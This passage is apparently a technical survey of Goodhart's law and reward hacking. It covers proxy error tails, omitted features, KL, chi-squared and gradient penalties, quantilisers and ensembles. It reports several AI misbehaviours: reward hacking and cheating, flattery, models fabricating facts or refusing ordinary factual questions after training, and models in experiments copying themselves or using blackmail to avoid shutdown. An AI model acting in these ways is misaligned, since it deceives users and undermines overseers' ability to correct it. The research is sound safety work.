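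*Causal* failure comes from changing the proxy directly instead of selecting by it. Suppose careful tutors tend to draw diagrams and explain well. If the service picks existing explanations that have diagrams, it gets more of the careful tutors' work, so pupils learn more. If it tells the language model to add a diagram to every draft, the predicted ratings rise but the explanations are no clearer. This can happen even to someone who understands the system perfectly, because intervening can make a correct model wrong, as when somebody builds enough windmills at a site to change the wind there.

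*Adversarial* failure involves another agent with its own goals. The freelance writers who add pointless diagrams are responding to the service's payments. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Adversarial failure can also happen without such payments. A publisher that wants to sell workbooks could put adverts only in explanations that the predictor is likely to overrate. Pupils could then see adverts often, even if few explanations contain them.

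These mechanisms often occur together, and we can't predict from the mechanism alone how far performance on the real aim will fall. That depends on how large the proxy's rarest errors are and whether they raise the scores of bad options.

### Mild errors and harsh ones

Start with a mild case. Let the true value V of a draft and the predictor's error E be independent, each with a standard normal distribution, and let the proxy be M = V + E. Because V and E have the same distribution and play the same part in the sum, they must have the same average for any given M. These averages add up to M, so

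expected true value given M = M/2

The proxy has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the draft with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 has an average proxy score of about 4.6 and an average true value of about 2.3. With a million drafts, the figures are 6.9 and 3.4. The gap between proxy and true value keeps growing, but searching more drafts never lowers the true value the service can expect.

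In a harsher case, each draft has a 50% chance of teaching the pupil. It is worth 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The predictor almost always ranks good drafts above bad ones, but one draft in 1,000 triggers a fault that adds a very large error. These errors vary so much that they alone decide which faulty draft ranks highest.

With probability 0.999ⁿ, a batch of n drafts has no faulty ones, and the service finds a good draft unless all n are bad. Otherwise it picks a faulty draft, which is good half the time. Therefore

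expected true value = 0.5 + 0.999ⁿ · (0.5 − 0.5ⁿ)

| Drafts (n) | Chance of at least one faulty draft | Expected value if half the faulty drafts are good | Expected value if all faulty drafts are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 700 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Selecting the best of ten drafts gives an almost perfect result, but selecting from 10,000 works no better than taking a single draft. An ordinary held-out test could easily miss the fault, because a sample of 500 drafts has a 61% chance of containing no faulty ones.

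The last column shows the results if every faulty draft is bad, rather than as likely to be good as any other, with all other assumptions unchanged. The service then does no better with about 700 drafts than it did at the start, and with 10,000 it almost never teaches anyone anything.

If a proxy's errors are independent of true value, choosing by the proxy is on average no worse than choosing at random, however large the errors are. Good and bad options draw their errors from the same distribution, so a better option is at least as likely to be chosen as a worse one. Optimisation can leave people worse off than no optimisation only if bad options tend to get more favourable errors.

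### What the tails decide

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, select options whose proxy exceeds a threshold and work out how their true value changes as the threshold rises, for several kinds of error. The proxy is again the true value plus an error, and in most of their results the error is independent of the true value.

Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1. If the threshold m is above 1, an option worth g passes when its error exceeds m − g, which has probability e^(−10(m − g)). Raising the threshold by 1 multiplies this probability by e^(−10) for every option, so the mix of good and bad options that pass stays the same. The average true value of the options that pass therefore rises to 0.90 as the threshold approaches 1, and does not change as the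 threshold rises further.

With heavier-tailed errors, the average falls again as the threshold rises. If the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to 1/x^2.5, a perfect option is 5.7 times as likely as a worthless one to pass a threshold of 2. That ratio drops to 1.27 at a threshold of 11 and 1.03 at 101. Good and bad options end up almost equally likely to pass, and the average returns to 0.5, as in the harsh example.

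Heavy-tailed errors do less harm if true values are heavy-tailed too. The symmetry argument for M/2 doesn't require a normal distribution, so it also holds for heavy tails with a finite mean, provided that values and errors have the same distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if both follow power laws and the error has the thinner tail, the proxy remains an excellent guide however high the threshold. If the error's tail is sufficiently thicker, the proxy eventually fails, though perhaps only at a very high threshold. In one of their examples, trouble began only when they kept about one option in four million.

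A high correlation between proxy and aim is therefore weak evidence that harder selection is safe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least the top 14% of options when the correlation is 0.99 and the errors follow a power law. If the errors are normally distributed instead, their rough formula gives a limit of one option in 50 billion, and the true value keeps rising even when selection is harder than that.

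Goodhart's law is called "strong" when the proxy and the true value become negatively correlated among the top options. If errors are independent of the true value, this only means losing some of an earlier gain. In the worst case, errors depend on the true value, and their tails get slightly thicker as it gets worse. Checking only the average and spread of the errors would not reveal this, because they still average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value. Yet as the selection threshold rises, the expected true value falls without limit.

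El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system that changes its users' tastes. The proxy estimated user satisfaction but underestimated how addictive the content was. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy's correlation with true satisfaction was 0.8. Yet the version with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score of any version was 56,539. They offer this as an illustration, not as evidence about real recommenders.

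Majka and El-Mhamdi study dependence more closely in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If value and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected true value above a high threshold m is approximately

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

When true values vary more than errors, this is always positive, so harder selection helps whatever the covariance. It can be negative when errors vary more. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −m/4, so each extra point of proxy lowers the true value by a quarter of a point. But such a proxy would be negatively correlated with the aim from the start, and an ordinary test on typical cases would show it.

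When errors have a heavy tail, the harm may not be apparent until the selection threshold is very high. In the other case that Majka and El-Mhamdi study, true values are positive and average 1, and low values tend to come with very large errors. As the threshold rises, the average true value falls towards zero, its minimum. They find that it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because fewer options then pass the same threshold. If we compare equal shares of options, the difference disappears, and the top hundredth has an average true value of about 0.01 whichever tail the error has.

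### Leaving something out

Bad options often get favourable errors because the proxy ignores something people care about and a limited resource forces a trade-off. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the sum of the squares of the four amounts cannot exceed 100.

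The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy because diversity and well-being are hard to measure. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, and that no amount can go below zero.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
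| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the trade is worth making, because revenue and engagement are scarce and easy to increase. The true value peaks when all four quantities are equal, then falls below its starting point. As the proxy rises by its last 0.14 points, the true value falls by almost 2 points.

The loss stops there only because diversity and well-being can't fall any further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stronger result for cases where an omitted quantity can fall far enough. They also assume that going too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as tends to happen when returns diminish. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that leaves something out eventually drives the true value below any given level. Many real losses are limited, since a pupil's interest in algebra, for example,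 can't fall below zero. The theorem doesn't imply an arbitrarily large loss in such cases, but the true value may still end up below its starting point.

The result also requires that nobody intervenes. If the system has to keep diversity and well-being constant, every gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. People can also change the proxy as they go, always including the quantities that currently add the most value per unit of resource. This works if the system doesn't waste resources and moves slowly compared with how often people check it. In the example, they would stop the system at 5 units of each quantity, where all four matter equally. But they would need to know the community's well-being, which the designers left out of the proxy because it was so hard to measure.

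### Is any imperfect proxy safe?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, moving to a policy with a higher proxy score can never reduce the true reward.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. Rewarding it only for the attic and the bedroom is safe in this sense, because any outcome with a higher reward has at least one more of those two rooms clean, and a clean kitchen can make up for only one room. Rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe, because this proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, although two clean rooms are better than one.

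Safety is much harder to achieve once policies can involve chance. Suppose the tutoring service has poor, fair and good explanations, truly worth 0, 1 and 10, and a proxy that scores them 0, 5 and 10. The proxy puts them in the right order. Compare a policy that always gives a fair explanation with one that gives a good explanation 40% of the time and a poor one otherwise. The proxy scores the first policy 5 and the second 4, but their true values are 1 and 4.

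Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable if the optimiser can choose from all such random policies. If neither the proxy nor the true reward is constant, the proxy is then safe only if both rank every policy in the same order. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't remove the problem.

An earlier theorem shows that a useful simplification usually exists if there are finitely many policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem. With only two policies that differ in true reward, a proxy must rank them correctly, rank them the wrong way round or treat them as equal, so no simplification can be both safe and informative. The corrected version requires that the policies' *visit counts*, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, don't all lie on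 one line.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard "clearly too restrictive" because it rules out almost every proxy that people might use. Skalse and colleagues largely agree. Their definition counts a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value as a problem, even if no optimiser would find it. They note, for example, that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. They conclude that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem shows that almost no imperfect proxy is safe against every possible search, but whether a particular search will do harm depends on the path it takes.

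### The path a search takes

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe that path geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Each reward function is represented by the direction in which its score rises fastest.

Suppose a tutoring program can divide up to 3 units of effort between x units of worked examples and y units of questions. The true reward is x + 2y and the proxy is 2x + y. If the program starts from no effort, the proxy rises fastest when it adds two units of examples for each unit of questions. The program runs out of effort at x = 2 and y = 1, where the proxy is 5 and the true reward is 4. It can then raise the proxy only by replacing questions with examples. At x = 3 and y = 0, the proxy has risen to 6 and the true reward has fallen to 3.

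As long as the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, a search that starts inside the solid at first improves the true reward. It may begin to lower the true reward when it reaches a face and has to turn. A proxy can therefore work well for much of a training run and then start to do harm, even if none of its errors are heavy-tailed.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small simulated worlds, such as grids and randomly generated environments. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, counting cases where it still ended above its starting point. The researchers generated the rewards at random, whereas engineers try to make a proxy match their aim, so the figure doesn't estimate how often real systems fail.

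The geometry also gives a stopping rule when the angle between the proxy and the true reward has a known upper limit. The search should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below its steepest possible gain times the sine of that angle. In the example, the angle is about 37 degrees and its sine is 0.6. Along the boundary, the proxy rises at only 0.32 times its steepest rate, so the program stops at x = 2 and y = 1.

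This rule prevented a fall from the peak in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it has to prevent a fall for every true reward within the angle. If the true reward had been 3x + 2y, which is closer to the proxy, further optimisation would have raised it from 8 to 9. The rule is therefore most useful when a fall would be much worse than a missed gain.

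### The argument for catastrophe

The results so far show that strong optimisation can do harm under certain conditions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues from five premises that these failures tend to be catastrophic for a sufficiently capable agent.

1. The objective scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, and nobody changes it after the agent starts.
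2. The agent understands its environment and finds the best policy for this objective.
3. Knowing how good one outcome is says nothing about any other.
4. The designer can't tell in advance which outcomes will be attainable, and any particular one probably won't be.
5. Skilfully pursuing an arbitrary objective would be far worse than acting at random.

They support the last premise by comparing two robots. One that moves at random falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent one that pursues a randomly chosen goal may rearrange the world beyond recognition. They choose a threshold between these two levels of performance and call anything below it catastrophic.

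From these premises they derive a minimum amount of information about people's wishes that a safe objective must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) · KL

Here p is the highest probability that any single outcome is attainable. The KL divergence, in bits, is between a coin whose probability of heads is the lowest acceptable value and a coin whose probability of heads is close to the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. The reasoning is that if each outcome is attainable only one time in a million, the objective has to specify a safe outcome for each of about a million possible situations.

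Marklund and colleagues expect the total to be impossibly large. They suggest that describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of such descriptions. But the bound is very sensitive to how rare good outcomes are. Suppose the lowest acceptable value is 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields 0.01, and p is one in a billion. The divergence is then about 2.3 bits, and the bound is 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, which fits on a phone. Good outcomes would have to be vastly rarer than this for the bound to reach their figures.

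Current systems clearly don't satisfy the third premise. If the value of one answer gave no information about the value of any other, a reward model could never beat chance on new answers, but Gao and colleagues' reward models did so with a few thousand comparisons. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have equal value. They argue that p stays just as small, assuming the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

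That assumption is doubtful for broad groups, such as all the detailed histories in which a power grid keeps running much as before. In almost any environment, a capable agent could bring about at least one of these histories, even though it couldn't bring about most of them. Since the bound uses the most attainable group, one group like this is enough to make the factor 1/p small. The theorem then no longer shows that a simple objective would be unsafe, though the objective could still be unsafe.

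The first two premises also describe an agent rather different from today's language models. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model, and they revise their objectives between versions. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen system isn't explicitly optimising an objective when people use it, though it might behave as if it were. They leave the safety of frozen systems and of regularly updated objectives to future work.

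They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Unless random policies are all equally good, some combination of proxy and level of optimisation does better than acting at random, however few bits the designer can provide. But the proof doesn't show how to find that level.

### The argument for a limit fixed in advance

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) starts from two points that few researchers would dispute. Training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because models, data and computing time are finite, and no formal objective fully captures what its developers want.

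Maier and colleagues next apply the results on tails to this discrepancy. How much harm it does depends on how its tail compares with the tail of the true value. Nobody can write down the true value of a general-purpose system, so nobody can know either tail, and developers can't tell in advance where optimisation will start to do harm. They consider the harmful case a plausible default, since a discrepancy can grow in any direction that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They also argue that capable agents will tend to preserve themselves and resist correction, because this helps with almost any goal. A failure could then be irreversible, so developers should set a limit beforehand, for example by stopping training early or restricting the model's size.

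People can judge examples of things they can't define, so they may be able to learn about the tail even if nobody can write the true value down. In the harsh example, checking 3,000 random drafts by hand would turn up at least one faulty draft 95% of the time, which is enough to warn against choosing from thousands. This works only if the sample comes from the same source as the options the search will consider. A policy that changes during training can reach behaviour that no earlier sample contained, so the worry of Maier and colleagues has more force there.

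The claim about the default is also uncertain, because the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Independent errors of any kind can undo the gains from optimisation but can't push the average result below its starting point, so the argument for harm requires a reason to expect errors to favour bad options. Omitted features and gaming both provide one. The strength of the effect in a given system has to be measured, and the cheating rates that Gray Swan found suggest that it varies a great deal between models.

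As evidence for the last step, Maier and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which models tried to copy themselves elsewhere or used blackmail to avoid being shut down. These experiments show that models can resist correction, but not how more optimisation changes this tendency. This last step is the main reason for setting the limit in advance. Noticing the decline and withdrawing the update was enough to deal with the flattery in GPT-4o, but it wouldn't work with a system that could prevent its own withdrawal.

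Even then, the argument doesn't establish how low the limit should be. Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for when to stop, but using it requires already knowing roughly how far the proxy is from the aim.

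## How does regularising the optimiser help, and when does it fail?

Developers who don't know how much a proxy differs from the aim can still limit how far a search moves from a model they already trust. When training a chatbot, they usually subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows with the KL divergence between the new policy and the *base policy*, the language model before the search.

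### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let P(x) be the probability that the base policy gives answer x, π(x) the probability under the new policy, and r(x) the proxy reward. Training then maximises

average of r under π − β · KL(π‖P)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

π\*(x) = P(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of P(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(x) and substituting it into the objective gives

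β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π\*, which multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a question has only two possible answers. The base policy gives a sound answer 99% of the time, and the reward model scores it 1. The other 1% of the time it gives an *exploit*, a bad answer that the reward model wrongly scores 10. With β = 1, the sound answer has a weight of 0.99 · e, about 2.7, and the exploit has a weight of 0.01 · e¹⁰, about 220.

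| β | Share of outputs that are the exploit | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 47.6% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.01 |

A moderate change in β is enough to turn a policy that almost always uses the exploit into one that rarely does. But no value of β brings the exploit's rate below the base policy's 1%, because the penalty only pulls the policy back towards the base policy.

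The penalty also holds back good answers. The formula contains only the base probability and the proxy reward, so it can't distinguish a rare good answer from a rare exploit. If the second answer in the table deserved its reward of 10, β = 5 would still limit it to 6% of outputs.

### What the penalty does in practice

Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in their reinforcement learning experiments and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, though they warned that the result might be sensitive to the training settings.

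Their training algorithm also limited how far each update could move from a recent version of the policy. This seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and they didn't know why.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for π\* expresses the reward as β ln(π/P) plus a constant, which lets them fit the policy directly to people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods still over-optimise, with the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured for reinforcement learning, though here GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

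More recent experiments are more favourable to the KL penalty. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama models against proxy reward models, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score. But the gold score levelled off and hardly fell. With the penalty weight β at 0.01 or 0.05, it ended at most 0.007 standard deviations below its peak, compared with 0.067 at β = 0.001. These were single runs, but they fit the view that a KL penalty can keep the gold score from falling without preventing optimisation that raises only the proxy score.

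An average that levels off can hide specific failures. Wang and colleagues asked their models about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. The models invented details in 83% to 95% of cases before this training, and in 97% to 100% after training against the Qwen proxy, which gave higher scores to confident, specific answers. Models trained against the Llama proxy, which gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent, invented details much less often. But they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

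### Retraining the reward model

Another option is to update the reward model as the policy moves. Developers collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model on them, and continue the search. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d), where β is the coefficient of damage and not the strength of a penalty. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and every round has the same coefficients, the gains add up to

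R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Retraining k times therefore adds βd ln k to the gain. With the earlier values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round gained 1.8 at d = 4.5. Dividing the same distance into four rounds would add 0.4 × 4.5 × ln 4, or 2.5, for a total of 4.3. The increase is large because each round begins on the steep early part of the curve.

The gain from ever shorter rounds is limited, and the formula predicts otherwise only because it breaks down at very small distances. Retraining also leaves α unchanged, so it doesn't remove the part of the gap attributed to the optimiser's curse.

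Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that fully retraining the reward model in every round also takes too much computing power. They instead feed the policy's internal activations into the reward model and update only a small part of it after each step. This raised the win rate over ordinary reinforcement learning by 5.2 to 8.0 points on a standard chatbot test and by 6.3 points on summaries. However, the updates use no new human labels. They treat the answer with the highest predicted reward in each group as the better one and the answer with the lowest as the worse, so an exploit that already ranks first would count as a good example. New human comparisons could correct this mistake.

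### When the reward has a heavy tail

A KL penalty can also fail completely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

The construction makes extreme rewards slightly more common and leaves everything else almost unchanged. Suppose a base answer scores above x with probability 1/x³, for x ≥ 1, and the new policy raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t from 1/t³ to 10/t.

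| Threshold t | Base chance of exceeding t | New chance | KL divergence in nats | Rise in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 15 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 15 |

As the threshold rises, the same gain requires less divergence. The policy could gain 1,500 points instead of 15 by exceeding a reward of ten million once in 10,000 answers, at a divergence of only 0.004 nats. The other 9,999 answers would be no better than before, so if the extreme rewards come from errors, the true value would hardly change.

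This trick doesn't work when the tail is light. If the chance of exceeding x were e⁻ˣ, raising the chance of exceeding t to 10/t would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however large t was. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a light tail, a limit on KL divergence always limits the average reward. With a heavy tail, the sum Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite for every β, so no best policy exists.

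They also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent, both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit. In the extreme, the penalty is therefore unnecessary under these conditions and useless when the error has a heavy tail.

The negative theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for the outcome, since people end up about as well off as before. A policy does worse than the base policy only if bad answers tend to get more favourable errors, as the last section explained.

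To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. On 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, Starling's rewards were roughly normally distributed, so they had a light tail. On random strings of words and symbols, the smaller model's rewards also looked normal, while Starling's were harder to interpret. They then searched automatically for strings that Starling would score highly. The best one was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.026.

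This is reassuring about these two models, but a sample of 16,000 texts can't show much about rewards that occur once in a million, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. A light tail also doesn't explain why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value were not independent.

They give an example of how little dependence is needed. Suppose true values are normally distributed with a variance of 1. The proxy has normal errors with a variance of 4 for options whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and is perfectly accurate for all others. Options with extreme proxy scores then come almost entirely from the middling group, because only they can have large errors. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected options approaches 1. The paper gives the limit as 0, but within the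 middling group the best options need the smallest errors to pass. If every option had errors with a variance of 4, the average would keep rising, so making the proxy more accurate for the best options has made selecting by it less useful.

### Limiting the ratio more strictly

All these failures involve answers whose probability rises by an enormous factor. A KL penalty does little to stop this because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio π/P. The *chi-squared divergence* uses the square of the ratio instead:

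χ²(π‖P) = ½ Σ P(x) · (π(x)/P(x) − 1)²

This divergence increases with the threshold. In the first row of the heavy-tail table, it is about 50,000, while the KL divergence is 0.15 nats.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that if rewards lie between 0 and R, a KL penalty can let an answer's probability rise by a factor of about exp(R/β). Adding a chi-squared penalty reduces this factor to about 1 + R/β.

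In the example with two answers, the exploit makes up 9.9% of outputs under either a chi-squared penalty with β = 1 or a KL penalty with β = 3.77. If we keep these strengths but replace the exploit with one that has a base probability of one in a million and a reward of 60, the new exploit makes up over 86% of outputs under the KL penalty and 0.006% under the chi-squared penalty.

A chi-squared penalty also has a statistical justification. A reward model's average error on a new policy's answers is at most about its typical error on the base policy's answers times √(1 + χ²), so penalising χ² limits how unreliable the reward model can become.

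Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate this with an example that uses 1,000 comparisons. Half the time, the base policy gives a safe answer with a reward of 0.5. It also gives each of two special answers once in 2,000 times. One special answer has a reward of 1, and all other answers have a reward of 0. About one dataset in seven contains neither special answer, so the reward model may assign the reward of 1 to the wrong one. If it does, a policy trained with a KL penalty at β = 0.072 gives the worthless special answer half the time. With a chi-squared penalty at β = 0.032, the policy gives that answer 0.9% of the time and the safe answer almost all the rest.

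In this simple case, doubling the KL penalty would reduce the worthless answer's share to 3%, so careful tuning would be enough. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also construct a more complicated case in which no penalty strength works. Their method is guaranteed to produce a policy nearly as good as any other that the data cover well. But the error bound contains the factor exp(2R), which is about 22,000 when R is 5, and the best β depends on quantities that nobody can observe.

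*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, applies a chi-squared penalty to agents that take many steps. The penalty compares how often the trained policy and the reference policy reach each situation and take each action there, not just which actions they choose. This matters because a rare action can have lasting effects. An agent that deletes a shared file once in 1,000 steps chooses almost the same actions as one that never does, but after the deletion it works in a very different situation.

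Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the proxy has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward under the base policy. If we express both rewards in standard deviations, the proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an uncorrelated error. A change of policy can raise the average of that error by at most √D, where D is the chi-squared divergence without the factor of ½. Therefore

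gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √(1 − ρ²) · √D) / ρ

With a correlation of 0.6, a policy that gains one standard deviation of proxy reward at D = 1 must gain at least 0.33 standard deviations of true reward. At D = 4 the bound is −1, so the same proxy gain no longer guarantees an improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the corresponding penalty strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²), so a weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty.

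Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood sugar regulation and chatbot training. In all four, penalising visits produced a higher true reward than penalising actions. The chi-squared version was also less sensitive to the penalty's strength than the KL version. But engineers must train an extra network to estimate the divergence, and they need some measurements of the true reward to know the correlation. If the best strategy involves situations that the base policy never reaches, the divergence is infinite and the method rules it out.

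*Quantilisers*, which Taylor proposed in 2016, limit the ratio directly. A quantiliser ranks the base policy's options by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so no option's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q. The expected value of any non-negative harm measure is therefore at most 1/q times its value under the base policy, including for harms nobody anticipated. If the base policy causes serious harm once in 100,000 answers, picking from the top tenth causes it at most once in 10,000.

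Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, since drawing n options can raise the probability of any one of them by at most a factor of n. In both cases, the bound is useful only if the base policy rarely produces harmful outputs. The exploit that appears in 1% of base answers could make up 10% of a quantiliser's outputs at q = 0.1, and all of them at q = 0.01. These factors also multiply over a sequence of decisions, so an agent that picks from the top tenth at each of six steps could make a harmful sequence a million times as likely.

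### Pessimism and ensembles

These limits all use the base policy as a guide to where the proxy is reliable. *Pessimism* instead lowers an option's score when the evidence for it is weak, so the search ranks options by the lowest value consistent with the data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues describe their chi-squared penalty as an indirect form of pessimism, because answers the base policy rarely gives are also rare in the data.

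An *ensemble* estimates the uncertainty more directly. Developers train several reward models, then use the lowest of their scores or subtract a penalty when they disagree. Suppose each model wrongly gives a very high score to one bad answer in 1,000. If three models make these errors independently, all three will overrate only one bad answer in a billion. But if a tenth of the errors are common to all three, they will all overrate about one in 10,000, and a search through tens of thousands of answers will probably find one.

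The evidence on ensembles is mixed. Coste and colleagues found in 2024 that they help against over-optimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that they reduce it without eliminating it, partly because models with the same pretraining make similar mistakes. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, training on the lower score of two proxies from different families gave worse results than training on a single proxy. Judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the single proxy. The answers also grew to an average of 728 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Different pretraining didn't help enough, possibly because both proxies had learned from the same comparisons.

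### Avoiding sharp peaks

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the policy move any distance from the base policy but discourage it from climbing steep peaks in the proxy reward. They reason that an exploit often depends on an exact detail, such as a particular arrangement of brackets, so a small change to the policy would lose most of the reward. A good answer should still score well if its wording changes slightly.

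The *gradient* is a list of how fast the average reward changes with each parameter of the policy. Ackermann and colleagues maximise

average proxy reward − γ · (length of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward rises by 1 on a broad hill as some parameter moves by 1, and by 2 on a narrow spike as it moves by 0.1. The slopes are 1 and 20, and their squares are 1 and 400. With γ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 on the hill and 4 on the spike, more than the spike's whole reward. The slope at the top of either peak is zero, so the penalty works by making the spike hard to climb.

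To apply gradient regularisation, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny step along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows which way to adjust the parameters to make the slope gentler. In one set-up, this increased the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the increase hardly mattered.

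The theoretical argument is that penalising the gradient favours flat peaks, where similar answers get similar proxy rewards. If the true reward changes smoothly, a proxy that gives two similar answers very different rewards must be wrong about at least one of them, so avoiding such pairs removes one source of error. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas a language model chooses between separate words. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong.

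Ackermann and colleagues first tested the idea indirectly. They kept a KL penalty but regularly replaced the base policy in it with the current policy. Late in each cycle, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote summaries that beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, up from 62.2% with an ordinary KL penalty. Weakening the ordinary penalty didn't achieve this. The result may also help explain why limiting movement from a recent policy seemed to work better for Gao and colleagues than the explicit penalty did.

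They then penalised the gradient directly, without a KL penalty. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 models. The first two rows give the share of chatbot answers that beat a reference answer, and the others give accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Task and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
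| Chatbot answers, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, checked by rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, checked by rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
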